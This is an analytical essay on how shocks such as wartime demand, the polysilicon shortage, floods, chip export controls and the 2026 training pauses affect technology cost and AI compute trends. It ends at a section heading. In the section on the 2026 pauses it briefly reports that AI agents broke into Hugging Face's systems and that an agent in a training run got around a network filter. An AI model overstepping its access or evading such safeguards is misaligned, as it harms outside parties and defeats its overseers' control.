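### How to test a trend with a shock

A good test case starts with a dated disturbance from outside the series. The forecaster fits a trend to the earlier data only, extends it past the disturbance, and compares the line with what happened. One way to write the comparison is

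$$y_t = a + bt + \delta S_t + \kappa\,(t-t_s)\,S_t + e_t,$$

where $y_t$ is the logarithm of cost, $t_s$ is the date of the shock, and $S_t$ is 0 before that date and 1 after it. If the series returns to its old line, $\delta$ and $\kappa$ are both zero once the disturbance has passed. If it runs parallel to the line, $\delta$ measures a lasting level shock. If $\kappa$ differs from zero, the slope has changed, which is a growth shock.

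Changes in slope are hard to detect. In a random walk with drift, the estimated change in slope has a standard error of $K\sqrt{1/m+1/n}$, where $K$ is the size of the yearly shocks and $m$ and $n$ are the years of data before and after the event. For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond put $K$ at 0.15 and the drift at −0.10 a year. With 20 years of data before a shock and ten after it, the standard error is 0.058. Even if the price had stopped falling, the change would be less than two standard errors. A series may therefore show no clear break only because it is too short.

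### American production in the Second World War

Peacetime data rarely show whether higher production lowers costs, because costs may also fall over time and lower prices increase sales. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, avoided much of this problem by studying American military production during the Second World War, when the fighting largely determined what the armed forces ordered. A board that reviewed army procurement in 1943 wrote that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942.

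Orders also rose, levelled off and fell, so cumulative production did not follow a smooth exponential. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September, and had cut output sharply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car kept falling more or less continuously. That fits Wright's law, since cumulative production was still rising, but it would also fit a cost that falls with time alone. To tell these apart, the researchers compared many products whose cumulative production grew at different rates. Their main equation was

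$$\Delta \ln c = \alpha + \beta\,\Delta \ln Z,$$

where $c$ is cost, $Z$ is cumulative production, and $\Delta$ is the change from one month to the next. The constant $\alpha$ is the monthly change in cost that would occur without any further production experience. When they added current output to the equation, it made almost no difference.

| Measure of cost | Data | Average monthly fall | Fall per doubling of experience | Share of the fall due to time |
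|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit, mostly aircraft | 152 series | 6.6% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit cost, all kinds of war material | 523 products | 0.8% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 7 army branches | 0.8% | 7% | 54% |

Experience accounts for the rest of the fall in each row. For labour, cumulative production grew about 20% a month, which lowered labour per unit by about 4.4% a month, and time lowered it by another 2.2% a month. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that experience and time mattered "in roughly similar proportions".

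The even split is only approximate. For contract prices, neither effect was statistically significant in the main regression, and the effect of experience vanished when Lafond and colleagues gave each branch its own time trend. They also had to estimate how much of each product the country had made before the war, and other plausible estimates raise the share due to time, though not above about 70%. An earlier study of Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle found that productivity stopped improving when the plant cut production, but this result did not hold across the larger dataset.

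The time effect also includes any wartime change that lowered costs for all products. Federal spending on research grew very fast, and the study had no product-level figures for it. The time effect might therefore have been smaller if that spending had stopped.

The study does not compare wartime costs with a trend fitted to pre-war costs, so it can't show whether they returned to that trend. It does indicate how much a change in production growth affects cost. Suppose a cost falls by 10% a year, half because of experience and half because of time. If cumulative production stops growing, the cost still falls by about 5% a year. A forecaster who extends the old trend would correctly predict that costs keep falling but overestimate how fast. The result may apply less well to AI, because wartime factories mostly made fixed designs, while AI developers keep replacing theirs.

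### Did computing grow smoothly through the Depression and the war?

The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes the stronger claim that computing power per dollar grew along a smooth exponential path through the Great Depression and the Second World War, as engineers moved from mechanical calculators to relays and then to vacuum tubes. If that were true, it would be strong evidence for extrapolating without knowing current conditions.

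William Nordhaus compiled a record of computing costs going back to calculation by hand. He found a major break in the trend around the Second World War, when slow progress became much faster. This was an upward shock, so a forecaster who extended the trend of the 1930s would have badly underestimated post-war computers.

Neither man's data can show what happened from year to year, so they can't show that the Depression had no effect. Only a few machines represent the 1930s and early 1940s, and some of these were one-off projects that were never sold, so their prices are estimates. Setbacks are also hard to see on the charts. On a logarithmic axis that covers 15 factors of ten, a halving takes up only 2% of the height. A chart that includes only record-setting machines can't show a decline, because a year without a better machine adds no point.

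### The polysilicon shortage and solar modules

The best price records of a supply shock come from solar power. On 1 January 2004, Germany raised the price it guaranteed for solar electricity. According to Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon Price Trend* (2025), German installations more than quadrupled that year and world installations rose 90%. Most solar modules are made from polysilicon, a very pure form of silicon that chip makers also buy. Its price on the spot market, where buyers pay for immediate delivery, rose from $28 a kilogram in 2003 to a peak of $475 in March 2008, then fell to $55–60 in the second half of 2009.

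The Economist's *Silicon rally* (2008) reported that the shortage had abruptly halted a fall in panel prices that had lasted about 40 years. Measuring the interruption requires a trend from before 2004. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) estimates that a module cost $29.07 a watt in 1980 and $4.08 in 2001, in 2015 dollars, a fall of about 8.9% a year. The next table extends this trend and compares it with average American prices from the US Energy Information Administration's *Average value of photovoltaic modules, 2006–22*, converted to 2015 dollars with the consumer price index.

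| Year | Average polysilicon spot price per kg | Module price per watt | Line fitted to 1980–2001 | Price relative to the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | $250 | $4.11 | $2.56 | 61% above |
| 2008 | $360 | $3.84 | $2.12 | 81% above |
| 2009 | $80 | $3.08 | $1.93 | 60% above |
| 2010 | $60 | $2.13 | $1.76 | 21% above |
| 2011 | $56 | $1.68 | $1.60 | 5% above |
| 2012 | $22 | $1.19 | $1.46 | 19% below |
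| 2013 | $17 | $0.76 | $1.33 | 43% below |

Measured against the old rate of decline, prices were more than six years behind the trend in 2008 and nearly six years ahead of it by 2013. The comparison is rough because the trend is based on worldwide costs, while the prices are American and include sellers' profits. But those differences are too small to explain swings of this size.

The module price rose far less than the price of silicon. In 2003 a module used about 14 grams of silicon per watt, which cost $0.39, or an eighth of the module's price per watt. By 2005 manufacturers had cut silicon use to 10 grams per watt. At the March 2008 spot price, those 10 grams would have cost $4.75, more than the module's full price per watt. Most manufacturers must have been paying much less, through long-term contracts. A forecaster who followed only the spot price would have greatly overestimated the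 effect on module prices.

*Relating Product Prices to Long-Run Marginal Cost* (Reichelstein and Sahoo, 2016) uses manufacturers' accounts to estimate what solar modules cost to make. Prices were close to costs from 2008 to 2010, which suggests that prices were high because expensive silicon had raised costs, not simply because module makers were charging more. From late 2011 prices fell well below costs because companies had built too many factories. Some of the fall below the old trend line was therefore temporary, like the earlier rise above it. But manufacturing costs were also falling faster than before. Materials, labour and factory overheads fell by about 38% with each doubling of cumulative output, compared with the historical 20% for module prices.

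Prices did not go back up to the old trend line afterwards. The American average for 2021 was less than half of what the line implies. Prices fell by an average of about 12% a year between 2001 and 2021, compared with 8.9% before. This change in slope is 0.037, which is smaller than the 0.047 given by the standard error formula, so this record isn't enough to establish that the underlying trend changed. Production also grew faster after 2004, which under Wright's law would make prices fall faster anyway.

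The choice of starting year strongly affects estimates of the new slope. TaiyangNews' *Solar PV Industry Sets 703 GW Shipment Record in 2024* reports that module prices fell 25.8% per doubling of cumulative output over 1976–2024, but 40.7% over 2006–2024. The second period starts when prices were far above trend, so the 40.7% includes the price drop from the end of the shortage as well as progress in the technology. Changes of data source can also distort the slope. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* combines three sources, switching in 2004 and 2010, close to the beginning and end of the shortage. Any mismatch between the sources would look like an effect of the shock.

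### What a forecaster in 2008 needed to know

In Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, forecasts that started from the latest value were the most accurate on average. In 2008 this method would have worked badly for solar modules. Applying the old rate of decline to that year's price would have given a forecast of $2.41 a watt for 2013, in 2015 dollars, about three times the actual price. Extending the line fitted to 1980–2001 gives $1.33, 1.7 times the actual price. Using only the trend since 2003 would have been worst. The price rose slightly from 2003 to 2008, from $3.10 to $3.49 before adjusting for inflation, so the forecast for 2013 would have been about $3.90, five times the actual price.

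The latest price was misleading because much of it reflected a shortage that was about to end. Evidence of this was available in the industry press but not in the price series. PV Tech's *Polysilicon pricing to begin ‘precipitous plunge’ in 2009, says iSuppli report* reported that more than 60 additional companies planned to make polysilicon by 2009. It forecast that output would rise from enough for 5.7 gigawatts of solar cells in 2008 to 19.4 gigawatts in 2010. In April 2008 the module maker Trina Solar cancelled its own polysilicon plant because supply was improving.

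Knowing current conditions helped a forecaster judge whether a jump would last, but it would have helped less with the timing. Prices collapsed in late 2008 partly because of new factories. The financial crisis also cut lending to solar projects, and Spain capped the capacity it would subsidise, which removed about 2 gigawatts of yearly demand.

### Hard disks and graphics cards

In October 2011, floods in Thailand stopped factories that made a large share of the world's hard disks and their parts. Shipments fell by more than 25% in the following quarter, and some retail prices at least doubled within weeks. The price per gigabyte had been falling by roughly a third a year before the floods, so a doubling reversed about 20 months of decline.

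Production recovered during 2012 and prices fell again, but the price per gigabyte then fell more slowly than it had before the floods. The floods may not have caused this slowdown, although the timing makes it look like a growth shock. Engineers were also finding it harder to store more data on each disk, and mergers had left only three large manufacturers. Both could have slowed the decline without a flood. A forecaster who knows when a disturbance began still has to rule out other changes that happened around the same time.

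The floods came from outside the industry, which makes them a cleaner test than the chip shortage of 2020–2022. During the pandemic, people bought more computers and games consoles while chip factories were already busy, and cryptocurrency miners bought large numbers of graphics cards. In 2021, buyers often paid double the list price or more for a new card. Computing power per dollar had been doubling roughly every two to three years, so a doubled price set buyers back about two to three years. By the summer of 2022, after cryptocurrency prices had collapsed, many cards were selling near list price again.

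A forecaster could miss this shock by using list prices. Manufacturers set list prices when they launch a card, and these did not follow the prices that shops and resellers charged. List prices may be the better guide to long-run progress, since the jump in shop and resale prices was temporary. But they would have given a poor estimate of how much computing a buyer could afford in 2021.

### How industries absorb a shock

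High prices encourage companies to build more capacity, but the polysilicon shortage lasted more than four years even though plants took only 18 to 24 months to expand. Solar companies assumed in 2004 that their suppliers would expand as demand grew. The suppliers, however, had invested heavily before chip sales slumped in 1998 and had lost money, so they refused to build until customers paid in advance. Wacker, then the second-largest producer, announced its first contracts with advance payment in April 2005.

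Once investors believed in the demand, they built too much. Almost 30 Chinese polysilicon companies suspended or abandoned production between September 2011 and mid-2012. Bernreuter Research finds a similar cycle in contract prices from 1981 to 2004, with seven to eight years between peaks and troughs. The cycle repeated when polysilicon reached $39 a kilogram in 2022 and then fell below $4.50 by the end of 2024, less than most producers' cash costs. PV Tech's *Polysilicon sector could see shortage by 2028 if leaders cut production* (2025) reports a warning that producers could respond by cutting so much capacity that another shortage follows.

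Investment therefore tends to end a shortage, but it can arrive too late for a given forecast. Investment also depends on suppliers' memories of the last slump and their confidence that demand will last. Delays matter especially for fast trends, because a quantity growing 4x a year would grow at least 256-fold in the four or more years it takes to build a new leading-edge chip factory.

Buyers can respond more quickly by using less of the scarce material or replacing it. In 2007 solar manufacturers obtained 60% more scrap silicon from chip makers than the year before, and production of thin-film modules, which don't use polysilicon, more than doubled. World solar installations grew 62% that year despite the shortage, and yearly installations rose more than fivefold from 2004 to 2008. The shock delayed the fall in prices but didn't stop production from growing, so manufacturers kept gaining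 experience.

Many of these substitutes disappeared when polysilicon became cheap again. One Canadian producer of a less pure alternative sold only two tonnes in the last quarter of 2009 and then stopped production. By 2023 thin-film modules had about 3% of the market, according to pv magazine's *ITRPV says solar module prices fell 50% in 2023* (2024). *Revisiting Thin Silicon for Photovoltaics* (2019) cites the collapse in polysilicon prices, along with breakage and other manufacturing defects, as reasons that very thin wafers were not widely adopted. Smaller savings in silicon lasted. Typical wafers went from 300 micrometres thick in 2001 to 180 in 2012, and manufacturers wasted less silicon when cutting them. Substitution may leave no lasting benefit if the alternative is profitable only at shortage prices.

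Industry roadmaps also help by giving suppliers a common rate of progress to plan for. The chip industry used Moore's law this way for decades. For solar power, VDMA's *ITRPV 17 Edition* (2026), a roadmap from a German engineering association, calculates that prices have fallen 26% per doubling since 1976 and lists the technical improvements needed to maintain that rate. A wafer maker and a cell maker who work from the same roadmap can prepare for the same design at the same time. This coordination may make a trend more stable than its separate causes alone would.

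According to pv magazine's *SEMI roadmap predicts average module power of 310Wp by 2025* (2015), the 2015 edition put the rate at 21% and said that the long-run average had held despite large market fluctuations between 2003 and 2013. That doesn't prove the roadmap caused the recovery, since silicon prices would have fallen anyway once new plants opened. A roadmap also can't help when engineers run out of ways to meet its targets, and it can't make suppliers invest. In 2004, polysilicon makers depended mainly on chip companies, and a plan that suited solar manufacturers would not have repaid the polysilicon makers' loans.

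### Memory and power for AI

AI developers have faced shortages of their own since 2025. Memory makers shifted production towards the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the price of ordinary memory rose steeply from late 2025. By the end of that year, SK Hynix and Micron, two of the three main producers, had committed their 2026 supply of high-bandwidth memory. Power was also scarce, and there were long waits for grid connections and for the gas turbines that some data centres use instead.

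AI's own growth helped to cause these shortages, so they are poor natural experiments and resemble the solar boom of 2004 more than the Thai floods. Memory prices could rise while compute grows rapidly, even if each price rise slows that growth. The companies that cause such a shortage may also outbid other buyers, leaving makers of phones and personal computers to absorb much of the loss.

Suppose memory makes up a fifth of the cost of an AI server and its price triples. The server then costs 40% more, and a fixed budget buys 29% less computing. If a company's computing capacity was growing 2.5x a year, this one-time price increase would delay it by about four and a half months. The same 40% increase in the price of a solar module would undo more than three and a half years of progress at the old rate. A fast trend can recover quickly from a price shock that would be a severe setback for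 a slow one, provided that companies can still get more chips by spending more.

Power could have a larger effect because it limits how many chips a company can run, however much it spends on them. The growth rates that Pilz and colleagues found for leading clusters imply that computing per watt rose only about 1.25x a year. If the clusters' power supply stopped growing and efficiency kept improving at that rate, a tenfold increase in speed would take about ten years instead of two and a half. Developers could avoid some of this slowdown by spreading a training run over several sites or building their own power plants. A lasting limit on new power would be a growth shock, whereas a delay of a few months in connecting one site would be a level shock.

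Epoch AI's estimates up to November 2026 show no clear break in the growth of compute. Chip sales may have slowed, which a memory shortage or a lull between chip generations could explain equally well. But the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x, so the shortage is unlikely to have severely restricted memory for AI chips.

The largest training runs might still have slowed unnoticed, because developers kept the size of these runs secret. Export controls and the developers' own pauses could also have affected training in the same months. Data centres that opened in 2026 used power and equipment that companies had arranged earlier, so missed orders and delayed grid connections from 2026 might not reduce the amount of compute in use until 2027 or later.

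## What policy shocks did to AI trends

A government that expects AI to improve quickly may restrict chips or training, so a policy shock can depend on a forecast in a way that the floods in Thailand did not. The Lucas critique applies to such cases. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships found in past data can fail under a new policy because people respond by changing their behavior.

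One of his examples was the trade-off between inflation and output. In simplified form,

$$y_t - y_t^{*} = a\,(\pi_t - \pi_t^{e}),$$

where $y_t$ is the logarithm of output, $y_t^{*}$ is its trend, $\pi_t$ is inflation and $\pi_t^{e}$ is the inflation people expect. Suppose $a$ is 0.5 and people expect inflation of 2%. In a year when inflation turns out to be 4%, output is 1% above its trend. An economist with many such years of data would find a stable relation between inflation and output. But if the government used that relation to justify 4% inflation every year, people would come to expect it, and the extra output would disappear.

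Lucas thought his argument mattered only occasionally for short-term forecasting. Forecasters of his day corrected their models using their latest errors, much as a random-walk forecast starts from the latest value, and he accepted that their forecasts were good. But he denied that this accuracy was evidence that the models could predict the effects of a new policy, and he called his objection fundamental for that question.

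An analyst can predict next year's training compute by extending the trend if no large policy change is coming. Estimating the effect of a limit on training compute is harder. Suppose an official finds that each tenfold increase in compute has come with ten more points on the ECI, and caps the size of training runs to hold scores down. Developers would probably put more effort into post-training and data, as OpenAI did with GPT-5 for commercial reasons. The same compute would then produce higher scores than before, so the cap would hold scores down less than the official expected.

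Lucas also noted that some relationships drift for reasons unrelated to policy, such as technological change, so when a trend changes after a new rule, the rule may not be the cause.

### Export controls on AI chips

American limits on chip exports to China are the longest-running policy shock in AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why governments choose to intervene on chips. Large clusters are easy to detect, sellers can refuse to supply a buyer, officials can count chips, and only a few companies make them. Data, algorithms and trained models are much easier to copy and share than chips.

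| Date | Change in American policy |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Exporters need a licence to sell China chips that combine high computing speed with fast links to other chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100 |
| October 2023 | New limits on total performance and on performance per area of chip, which also cover the A800 and H800 |
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence for the H20 |
| July and August 2025 | The government agrees to license the H20, in return for 15% of the revenue |
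| December 2025 and January 2026 | The president announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved Chinese buyers, in return for 25%, and officials begin to consider licences case by case |

Nvidia adapted its products to each rule. After the October 2022 rule, it slowed the links between its best chips and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. After the October 2023 rule, it designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's computing speed but can move data to and from memory faster. That makes it much better suited to running models than to training them. A forecaster who extrapolated the number of Nvidia chips sold to China would have missed both changes in what the chips could do.

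The US government tightened its export controls twice, extended them to the H20 chip, and then relaxed its position, while Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20 at all. A forecaster therefore can't use a single date to split the data into years with controls and years without.

### Chinese training compute before and after

Comparing individual models gives a rough idea of the gap. Tsinghua University trained GLM-130B in mid-2022, before the first rule. It had 130 billion parameters and was trained on about 400 billion tokens, which took about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP by the $6ND$ formula. Google's PaLM, from April of that year, took about eight times as much.

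For later models, Epoch AI has published estimates of training compute alongside ECI scores. The figures for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max are speculative:

| Model | Country | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | United States | March 2023 | $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ | 126 |
| Yi-34B | China | November 2023 | $6.1 \times 10^{23}$ | 117 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | December 2024 | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ | 133 |
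| Grok 4 | United States | July 2025 | $5.0 \times 10^{26}$ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ | 150 |
| Qwen3-Max | China | September 2025 | $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ | 145 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | January 2026 | $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ | 148 |

GPT-4 took 34 times as much compute as Yi-34B, so the gap between US and Chinese models looks much wider than in 2022. But the export controls can't explain GPT-4's size, because OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, two months before the first controls. Almost two years after Yi-34B, the gap was about the same, with Grok 4 taking 33 times as much compute as Qwen3-Max. Grok 4 took 86 times as much as Kimi K2.5.

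The growth rate depends just as heavily on the choice of final model. Chinese training compute grew 5.7x a year from Yi-34B to Qwen3-Max, but 2.7x a year from Yi-34B to Kimi K2.5. The American frontier grew 3.9x a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4, which is between the two. These figures can't show whether the controls slowed Chinese training, and they are even weaker evidence of how fast it would have grown without controls.

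The ECI series starts in January 2023, so the capability data have no baseline from before the controls. In Epoch AI's comparison of US and Chinese models, no Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after its release. That was the widest gap in the series, while the narrowest was 4 months and the average was 7.

If the controls had a lasting effect on growth, China's lag should keep getting longer. Suppose American compute grew 4x a year and the controls held Chinese growth to 3x. China would then fall another two and a half months behind every year, or about six months between the end of 2023 and the spring of 2026. The measured capability lag has not lengthened in this way. The controls may instead have caused a level shock, which would leave China a fixed time behind. Or Chinese developers may have lost compute and made up for it by other means, in which case the capability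 lag would not show the loss.

### How far behind is a model?

Most published estimates of the lag compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. In the first half of 2026 Epoch AI put the open-model lag at four months, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Other estimates range up to eight months or more:

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
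| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter rule |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Open models on cyber tasks, start of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Open models on cyber tasks, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
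| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, April 2026 | 8 months |

The two cyber estimates come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing centre.

The open-model lag is a poor measure of the effect of export controls, partly because not all open models are Chinese. Llama models were among the best open models in 2023 and 2024, and Meta, which makes them, faced no shortage of chips. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open, but Qwen3-Max is closed. So the mix of companies being measured changed as the lag rose from three months to four.

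The estimated lag also depends on the rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. Epoch AI refits the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores. It counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of those fits, so a noisy score makes an open model look closer to the frontier. If the open model's best estimate has to be higher, the lag is six months. The average gap in early 2026 gives a similar figure: 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for the frontier.

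A lag in months can shrink even if the gap in capability stays the same. A gap of 8 points equaled a year of progress when the ECI rose 8 points a year, but equals only about six months at 15 points a year. Part of the fall in the cyber estimate could come from faster progress at the frontier. Public frontier models can also improve more slowly than private ones, because American companies don't release all their best models. If OpenAI withheld a model for three months, the open-model lag would fall even if open models didn't improve.

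Developers of open models also appear to tune them more heavily for public tests. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported and about eight months behind on CAISI's own suite, which includes unpublished tests. CAISI chose the suite before it saw the results. DeepSeek's model scored within three percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on three mathematics contests, but 44% against 78% on an unpublished test of translating programs between programming languages. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, similarly finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post also warns that some tests may overstate the gap, because testers run open models through outside hosting companies that may degrade them.

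Chinese models lag American ones by different amounts on different tasks, and a single number for the lag hides this. News reports have often used the comparison most favourable to China. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives a gap of 2.7%, from Stanford's AI Index. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, beat the best American models on a test of web design. But a joint evaluation by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly below the frontier on cyber tasks. CAISI (2026) also judged GLM-5.2, probably the best open model when it came out, to be behind the American frontier overall.

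### How Chinese developers adapted

Sastry and colleagues listed better algorithms, chip diversion and evasion among the limits of any compute-based policy. Each can keep a capability trend going after a rule restricts its main input, but some last longer than others.

Stockpiles give the most temporary relief from export controls. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 after training it on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China until late 2023. In 2024, many companies were still using chips they had bought before the October 2023 rule, which delayed its effect. But when frontier training compute grows 4x a year, a company that buys four times the chips it needs can keep pace for only one year, and one that buys 16 times can keep pace for two.

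Official chip sales to China understate the compute its developers can use, because smugglers have brought in restricted chips and Chinese companies have rented chips in foreign data centres. Outsiders can't count the smuggled chips reliably, and the export rules did not generally prohibit the rentals. A forecaster who projected Chinese AI training from official sales would expect too large a slowdown.

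Developers can also get more out of each chip. Kimi K2.5, released six months after Grok 4, scored slightly higher with about one eighty-sixth of the training compute. Grok 4 used an unusually large amount of compute for its score, so GPT-5 is a fairer comparison. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the compute. The controls gave Chinese developers a strong reason to work on efficiency, but American developers were improving their algorithms too, so the controls can explain only part of this gain.

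Some of the saving may come from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one and so relies on the compute another company used to build it. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. If he is right, Kimi's progress depends partly on American progress.

Gan's model of two rival countries shows how much the spread of ideas could weaken export controls. The follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so halving the follower's compute would slow its own research by 29% but reduce its total progress by only about 5% at first. Gan derived the 81% from assumptions about how fast the follower catches up, not from data on China.

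The same dependence would slow the follower if the leader stopped. Fewer new ideas reach the follower as the gap closes, so in Gan's example it needs 12 months to make up a six-month lag. A forecaster who extended the Chinese trend through an American pause would therefore predict too early a date for China to catch up.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 two American companies interrupted some of their own training. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepared its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI took these steps after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July.

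Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It still finished training three models between July and October, so much of its training evidently continued during the pause.

OpenAI's second pause was broader. After an agent in a training run got around a network filter on 20 September, the company stopped other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever tools were involved. It said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, and it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. By November it had reached GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests the interruption to its research was short.

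A halt on grid approvals for data centres, as in Texas, affects AI development much later, because a company waiting for approval may be two or three years from using the power. Sites that are already connected are unaffected. Suppose computing capacity would have grown 2.5x in some future year, and a halt pushes a fifth of that year's additions into the next. Capacity would grow 2.2x instead, leaving it less than two months behind. The delay would be shorter if developers moved to other states.

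### Could the trend show a two-week pause?

If a two-week pause stopped all progress and nobody made up the loss, an index rising 15 points a year would lose

$$15 \times \frac{2}{52} \approx 0.6 \text{ points}.$$

Routine revisions to the ECI can be larger than this. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 139.6 in one edition of Epoch AI's table and 140.8 in a later one, although the model had not changed. The uncertainty around a single score is larger still. Epoch AI's interval for GPT-5 runs from 146 to 158.

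More models would help, but a short pause would still be undetectable. Suppose an analyst has ten record-setting models, evenly spaced in time, five before a pause and five after. Their scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 2 points. If she fits a line with the same slope on both sides and a possible drop in the middle, the standard error of the drop is about 2.6 points. A pause would have to lower scores by about 5 points, or four months of progress, for the drop to reach two standard errors. She would also have to wait for five more record-setting models, and other things would have changed by then.

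Even a long pause is hard to see in the data. The frontier score comes from the best model of any company, so if one company stops, another can keep the line rising. Companies also release models at irregular intervals, and a two-week delay is small compared with the usual gap between launches. An unbroken trend is therefore weak evidence that the pauses of 2026 had no effect, because the chart would look nearly the same whether OpenAI lost two weeks of progress or none.

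Researchers could answer the question better with the companies' own records, which show how many chips stood idle, whether staff moved them to other experiments, and which runs finished late. If the chips did other useful work during the pause, the true loss was less than 0.6 points.

### Restraint while compute keeps growing

Companies or governments may one day agree to much longer restraint. The White House Accord, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) points out. Gan models what would happen if companies did slow down while their stock of chips kept growing.

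The model covers the period from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Developers get from one to the other once they have done a fixed amount of research,

$$R = \int_0^{T} \big(x\,K(t)\big)^{1/2}\,dt,$$

where $K$ is installed compute, $x$ is the share that goes to capability research, and $T$ is the time it takes. Because of the square root, four times the compute doubles the speed of research. Compute doubles every six months and the starting share is 50%, which gives 18 months at full speed.

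Gan calculates that halving the research share would extend this only to 22.1 months, because a slower developer has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages. The same equation gives the effect of other restrictions:

| Restriction | Time to the second milestone |
|---|---|
| None | 18 months |
| Research share halved | 22 months |
| Compute doubles every 12 months instead of 6 | 22 months |
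| Research stops for the first 12 months, compute keeps growing | 23 months |
| Compute stays at its starting level | 32 months |
| Compute stays at its starting level, research share halved | 45 months |

A year-long pause delays the second milestone by only about five months if companies keep installing chips. A two-week pause at the start delays it by about five days. The companies would have to cut research to less than 0.1% of their compute to reach the 69 months that Gan finds best for them jointly. Freezing the number of installed chips has a much larger effect than a year-long pause, because no unused compute builds up.

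These results depend heavily on the square root, which Gan assumes for illustration and does not estimate from data. If research sped up in full proportion to compute, and the full-speed period still took 18 months, freezing compute would stretch it to about 61 months instead of 32.

Growing compute also makes a pause harder to enforce. In Gan's example of an agreement between countries, halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation from 18.9 months to 31.8, while doubling it prevents cooperation from starting. If both countries also continue safety research under verification, cooperation lasts 25.5 months. Gan also examines an AI Futures Project proposal to pause development from 2035 to 2040. A verified freeze on compute would make this pause easier to enforce, since a country that cheated in the fourth year would have no more chips than one that cheated in the first.

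Better algorithms would partly offset a cap on compute. Training compute has recently grown about 5x a year and algorithms have improved about 3x, so effective compute has grown about 15x a year. If a cap stopped growth in training compute but algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would still grow 3x a year. A capability index that rises with the logarithm of effective compute would slow from 15 points a year to about 6. The slowdown would be larger if developers needed ever larger experiments to find better algorithms, and smaller if the cap made them work harder on efficiency. Past data can't show how developers would respond, because none of it comes from a period when frontier companies faced such a cap. Lucas thought responses were easier to forecast when governments announced lasting rules that people understood, so responses to a published cap with a known end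 date would be easier to forecast than responses to a series of unplanned pauses.

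## How published AI forecasts compared with outcomes

People who follow the AI industry closely hear about new rules, chip shortages and training methods before these affect a trend. If that knowledge helps, their forecasts should be more accurate than forecasts that only extend past trends. Researchers have tested this most carefully on the costs of energy technologies.

### Experts and trend lines on energy costs

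Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, studied six technologies whose future costs experts had estimated in earlier studies. They made their own forecasts with Moore's law and Wright's law, starting from various past years, and compared both sets with actual costs in 2019. The models' medians were closer to the actual costs overall, and their ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did.

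Experts and models both underestimated how far costs would fall for almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was structural change in the energy sector, driven by widespread policies and social and market forces. The experts did worse than the models, even though only the experts could have allowed for new policies. Farmer and Lafond's long-range hindcasts had slightly overestimated progress, so always predicting faster progress would not fix the problem.

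Experts also tend to be overconfident. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) notes that earlier reviews found that actual values fell outside experts' ranges too often. In Meng and colleagues' forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were still generally narrower than the models'. The researchers acknowledge in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the comparison has limits. It covers one period and technologies with correlated costs, so it provides fewer than six independent tests.

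Experts may be more useful for describing a technology than for predicting its cost. In the 2024 study *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues asked experts about a technology's present state, including how complex its design was and how much each installation needed customising. They then used past experience curves for similar technologies to estimate how fast its cost should fall. When they tested the method on solar and wind power, 83–100% of the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs.

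### A survey of forecasts for 2025

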